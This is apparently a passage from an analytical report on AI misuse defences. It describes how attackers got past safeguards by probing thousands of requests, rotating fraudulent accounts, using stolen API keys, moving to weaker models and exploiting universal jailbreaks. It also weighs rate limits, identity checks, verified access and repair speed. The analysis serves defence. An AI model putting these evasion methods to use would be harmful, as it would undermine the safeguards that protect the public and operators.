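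The limit also assumes that the operator has no identity evidence linking the attacker's accounts. Real attackers often leave some, such as the shared payment methods that Anthropic found in one distillation campaign. If a flag on one account lets the operator ban 50 linked accounts, the attacker loses an average of 450 accounts before the first success instead of nine.

A further assumption is that the operator can't observe how anyone uses the answers. This is realistic for a chatbot, because an attacker can copy the answers and combine them on another machine. It is less realistic for an agent that builds and runs a program inside the operator's system, where a monitor can check the assembled result.

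The limit's practical importance depends on how many honest people make the same requests as attackers. Sun and colleagues wrote their lookalikes by putting the attackers' requests into harmless settings, and kept only tasks with at least ten lookalikes for every part. When they cut this to one lookalike per attack request, the running-summary monitor held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but it rose to 84% by the fifth. A request for a login page is close to the worst case for a defender because so many honest people make it, while very few may ask about an obscure step in a laboratory procedure. Nobody has measured how common these honest requests are in live traffic.

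Part of the harm from retries also depends on how the operator counts false alarms. Honest users retry too, and each further block uses up more of the 1% allowance. If the operator instead counted a harmless job as one false alarm only when every attempt at it was blocked, retries would not change the limit for an ideal monitor. This method is reasonable if a second block annoys a user much less than the first.

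### How blocked attackers have responded

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes attackers adapting similarly on a live service. In one distillation campaign, the operators first tested more than 12,000 requests to find out which kinds would get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the operators built a larger campaign on the few that worked. The safeguards could have had a high detection rate during the trial and still have failed, because the attackers needed only a few successful requests. A trial of that size can also help the defender detect the attack, since thousands of variations on one aim are the kind of repetition that the clustering monitor picked up in red-teaming.

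Bans often moved the activity elsewhere. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had access to a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and that the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool when Anthropic banned them. An attacker who can keep that many accounts in reserve isn't paying much for each one.

Another operator ran a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions access to American models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator's accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks it used. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. It also began using models with weaker safeguards for biology requests that Claude would refuse.

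Zhipu also switched models. It tried to get answers about cybersecurity from Claude Fable, gave up after the safeguards made the results worse, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose those models because they judged their safeguards weaker.

An attacker's move to a weaker model can still be a partial success for the defender. A researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. The classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help. The company is judging its own safeguards, but the estimate is plausible because neither model can do expert-level biology.

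An attacker who moves to a competitor's best model gives up much less. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking a leading model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between companies. For an attacker willing to use any of these models, the lowest cost matters most, and it was about $58 in July 2026. The two models with weaker safeguards did even worse when experts assembled the jailbreaks. With half as many attempts as the random search, the experts found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 instead of 63, and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of 18.

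Attackers also need less human work to adapt than they used to. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Those products protect ordinary computers, not AI services. But defenders have long relied on each new detection to slow attackers down, and a detection slows them much less when software can rebuild what was caught.

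All of these cases involve attackers whom Anthropic eventually caught, so they can't show how often adaptation succeeds. The attackers who adapted best may be missing from the report.

### Slower and less informative responses

Operators can teach attackers less by delaying penalties. If an operator bans accounts in batches a week after flagging them, an attacker who has sent thousands of requests can't easily tell which ones led to the ban. But the delay hides which requests were flagged only if the operator keeps answering them in the meantime. That may be tolerable for spam or for copying a model, where the harm comes from volume, but it makes no sense for help with a pathogen, where one answer could do most of the damage.

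An operator can instead refuse immediately but give no reason, so the attacker can't tell which detector flagged the request. This probably helps little against a persistent attacker, because the learning algorithm in Sun and colleagues' simulation needed only a yes or no. Honest users lose more, because without a reason they can't rephrase the request sensibly or write a useful appeal. This was part of the objection to Fable 5's hidden safeguards.

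Defenders can avoid this problem by making a successful attempt less valuable. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model. However, this also prevents customers from checking the full reasoning.

Rate limits slow attackers only if accounts are hard to get. With a limit of 200 requests a day, the trial of 12,000 requests would take one account 60 days, but 60 accounts could finish it in one day. A limit that low would also stop many coding agents doing legitimate work partway through the day.

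Limiting flags makes more sense than limiting requests. Suppose a user has to wait one minute after the first flag, and the wait doubles with each later one. An attacker flagged nine times on one account would wait about eight and a half hours in total, while an honest user with a single false alarm would wait one minute. But the operator would have to reset the wait regularly. Otherwise, a toxicologist who gets several false alarms a week would reach the fifteenth flag within two months, and would then have to wait about 11 days for that flag alone.

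### Identity checks and verified access

Identity checks make accounts more expensive and easier to link. Anthropic requires them when it detects signs of abuse, so most customers never have to show identification. Checking everyone would catch more attackers at the start, but it would also shut out honest people without accepted documents, and the company would have to protect a large store of identity documents.

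Attackers can get around these checks by stealing access from people who have already passed them. Anthropic found a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, which mixed the hacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners. A criminal group had used automation to pass identity checks at exchanges and marketplaces, and stored the verified accounts for later use. An identity check therefore makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how easily criminals can buy or steal a verified account.

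With verified access, the company checks a professional's identity and then relaxes the detectors for that person. Professionals have good reason to want this, since Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing, red-teaming and exploit development along with criminal hacking, as SecurityBrief UK reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. OpenAI has Daybreak, a tiered programme for vetted defenders, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi.

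Verifying specialists can also make the detectors on the general service more effective. In the invented example above, D was 100 because 100 honest requests looked like the attackers'. If 80 of those came from specialists who now use a verified service, D for the general service falls to 20. Blocking ten harmless requests then holds attack success to 50% instead of 90%. This works only for requests that come mainly from specialists. It doesn't help much with requests for login pages, because anyone might want one.

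In biology, Anthropic argues that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities. It bases this on two cases in which its classifier mostly let scientists continue using Claude to work on toxins. The classifier was built to keep novices away from known weapons, but the scientists were studying new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons. Nobody could reliably tell from the text what they intended.

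The people in these cases would have passed an employment check, because they were working scientists, some of them in state-supported programmes. A company therefore has to decide which institutions it trusts, as well as confirm that applicants work there. Independent researchers and students may find it hard to qualify.

Verified accounts are also worth more to a thief. Anthropic reports that criminal groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group broke into an AI vendor's test system, then used similar methods against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It tried to get an unreleased Claude model and failed. Operators of trusted-access programmes need to keep monitoring members, even if the thresholds are looser.

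### Finding and repairing weaknesses first

Attackers and defenders both search for weaknesses, and defenders benefit when attackers take longer to find one. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long. A novice would probably need far longer.

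That is a real improvement, but seven hours is only about one working day. The comparison covers just two systems, in the field that companies defend most heavily. The institute found much less progress in other fields and for some other companies' systems, and it found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. These figures predate Fable 5 and Astra, so they don't measure the safeguards on either.

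More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing them.

The time it takes to repair a weakness matters as much as the time it takes to find one. Suppose an expert needs one day to find a working jailbreak, the company takes 30 days to fix it, and the expert then starts again. The expert has a working jailbreak for 30 of every 31 days, or 97% of the time. If the company fixes each jailbreak after one day, the figure falls to 50%. It would also fall to 50% if repairs still took 30 days but each search took 30 days instead of one.

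Bug bounties let a company learn about weaknesses without waiting for an attacker to use them. They can also give false comfort. Anthropic's bounty testers found no universal jailbreak in one cascade, but experts later broke it. A bounty programme produces many reports of very different importance, so someone has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A shared scale would also let companies compare reports, if they applied it the same way. OpenAI runs a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing, and cites it as part of the evidence that Astra is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

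A company that finds a weakness can retrain a classifier with examples of the attack added to its training data. This is much faster than retraining the protected model, but a hurried fix can be too broad. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked the reported bypass but also flagged routine coding more often. The old weakness stays open while the company tests each update on harmless traffic. The company can shorten this delay by blocking broadly at first, provided it narrows the block later.

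Fixing vulnerabilities in one field may leave others exposed. The experts working with Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields they tested, they found about as many in the newer model as in the older one, or more.
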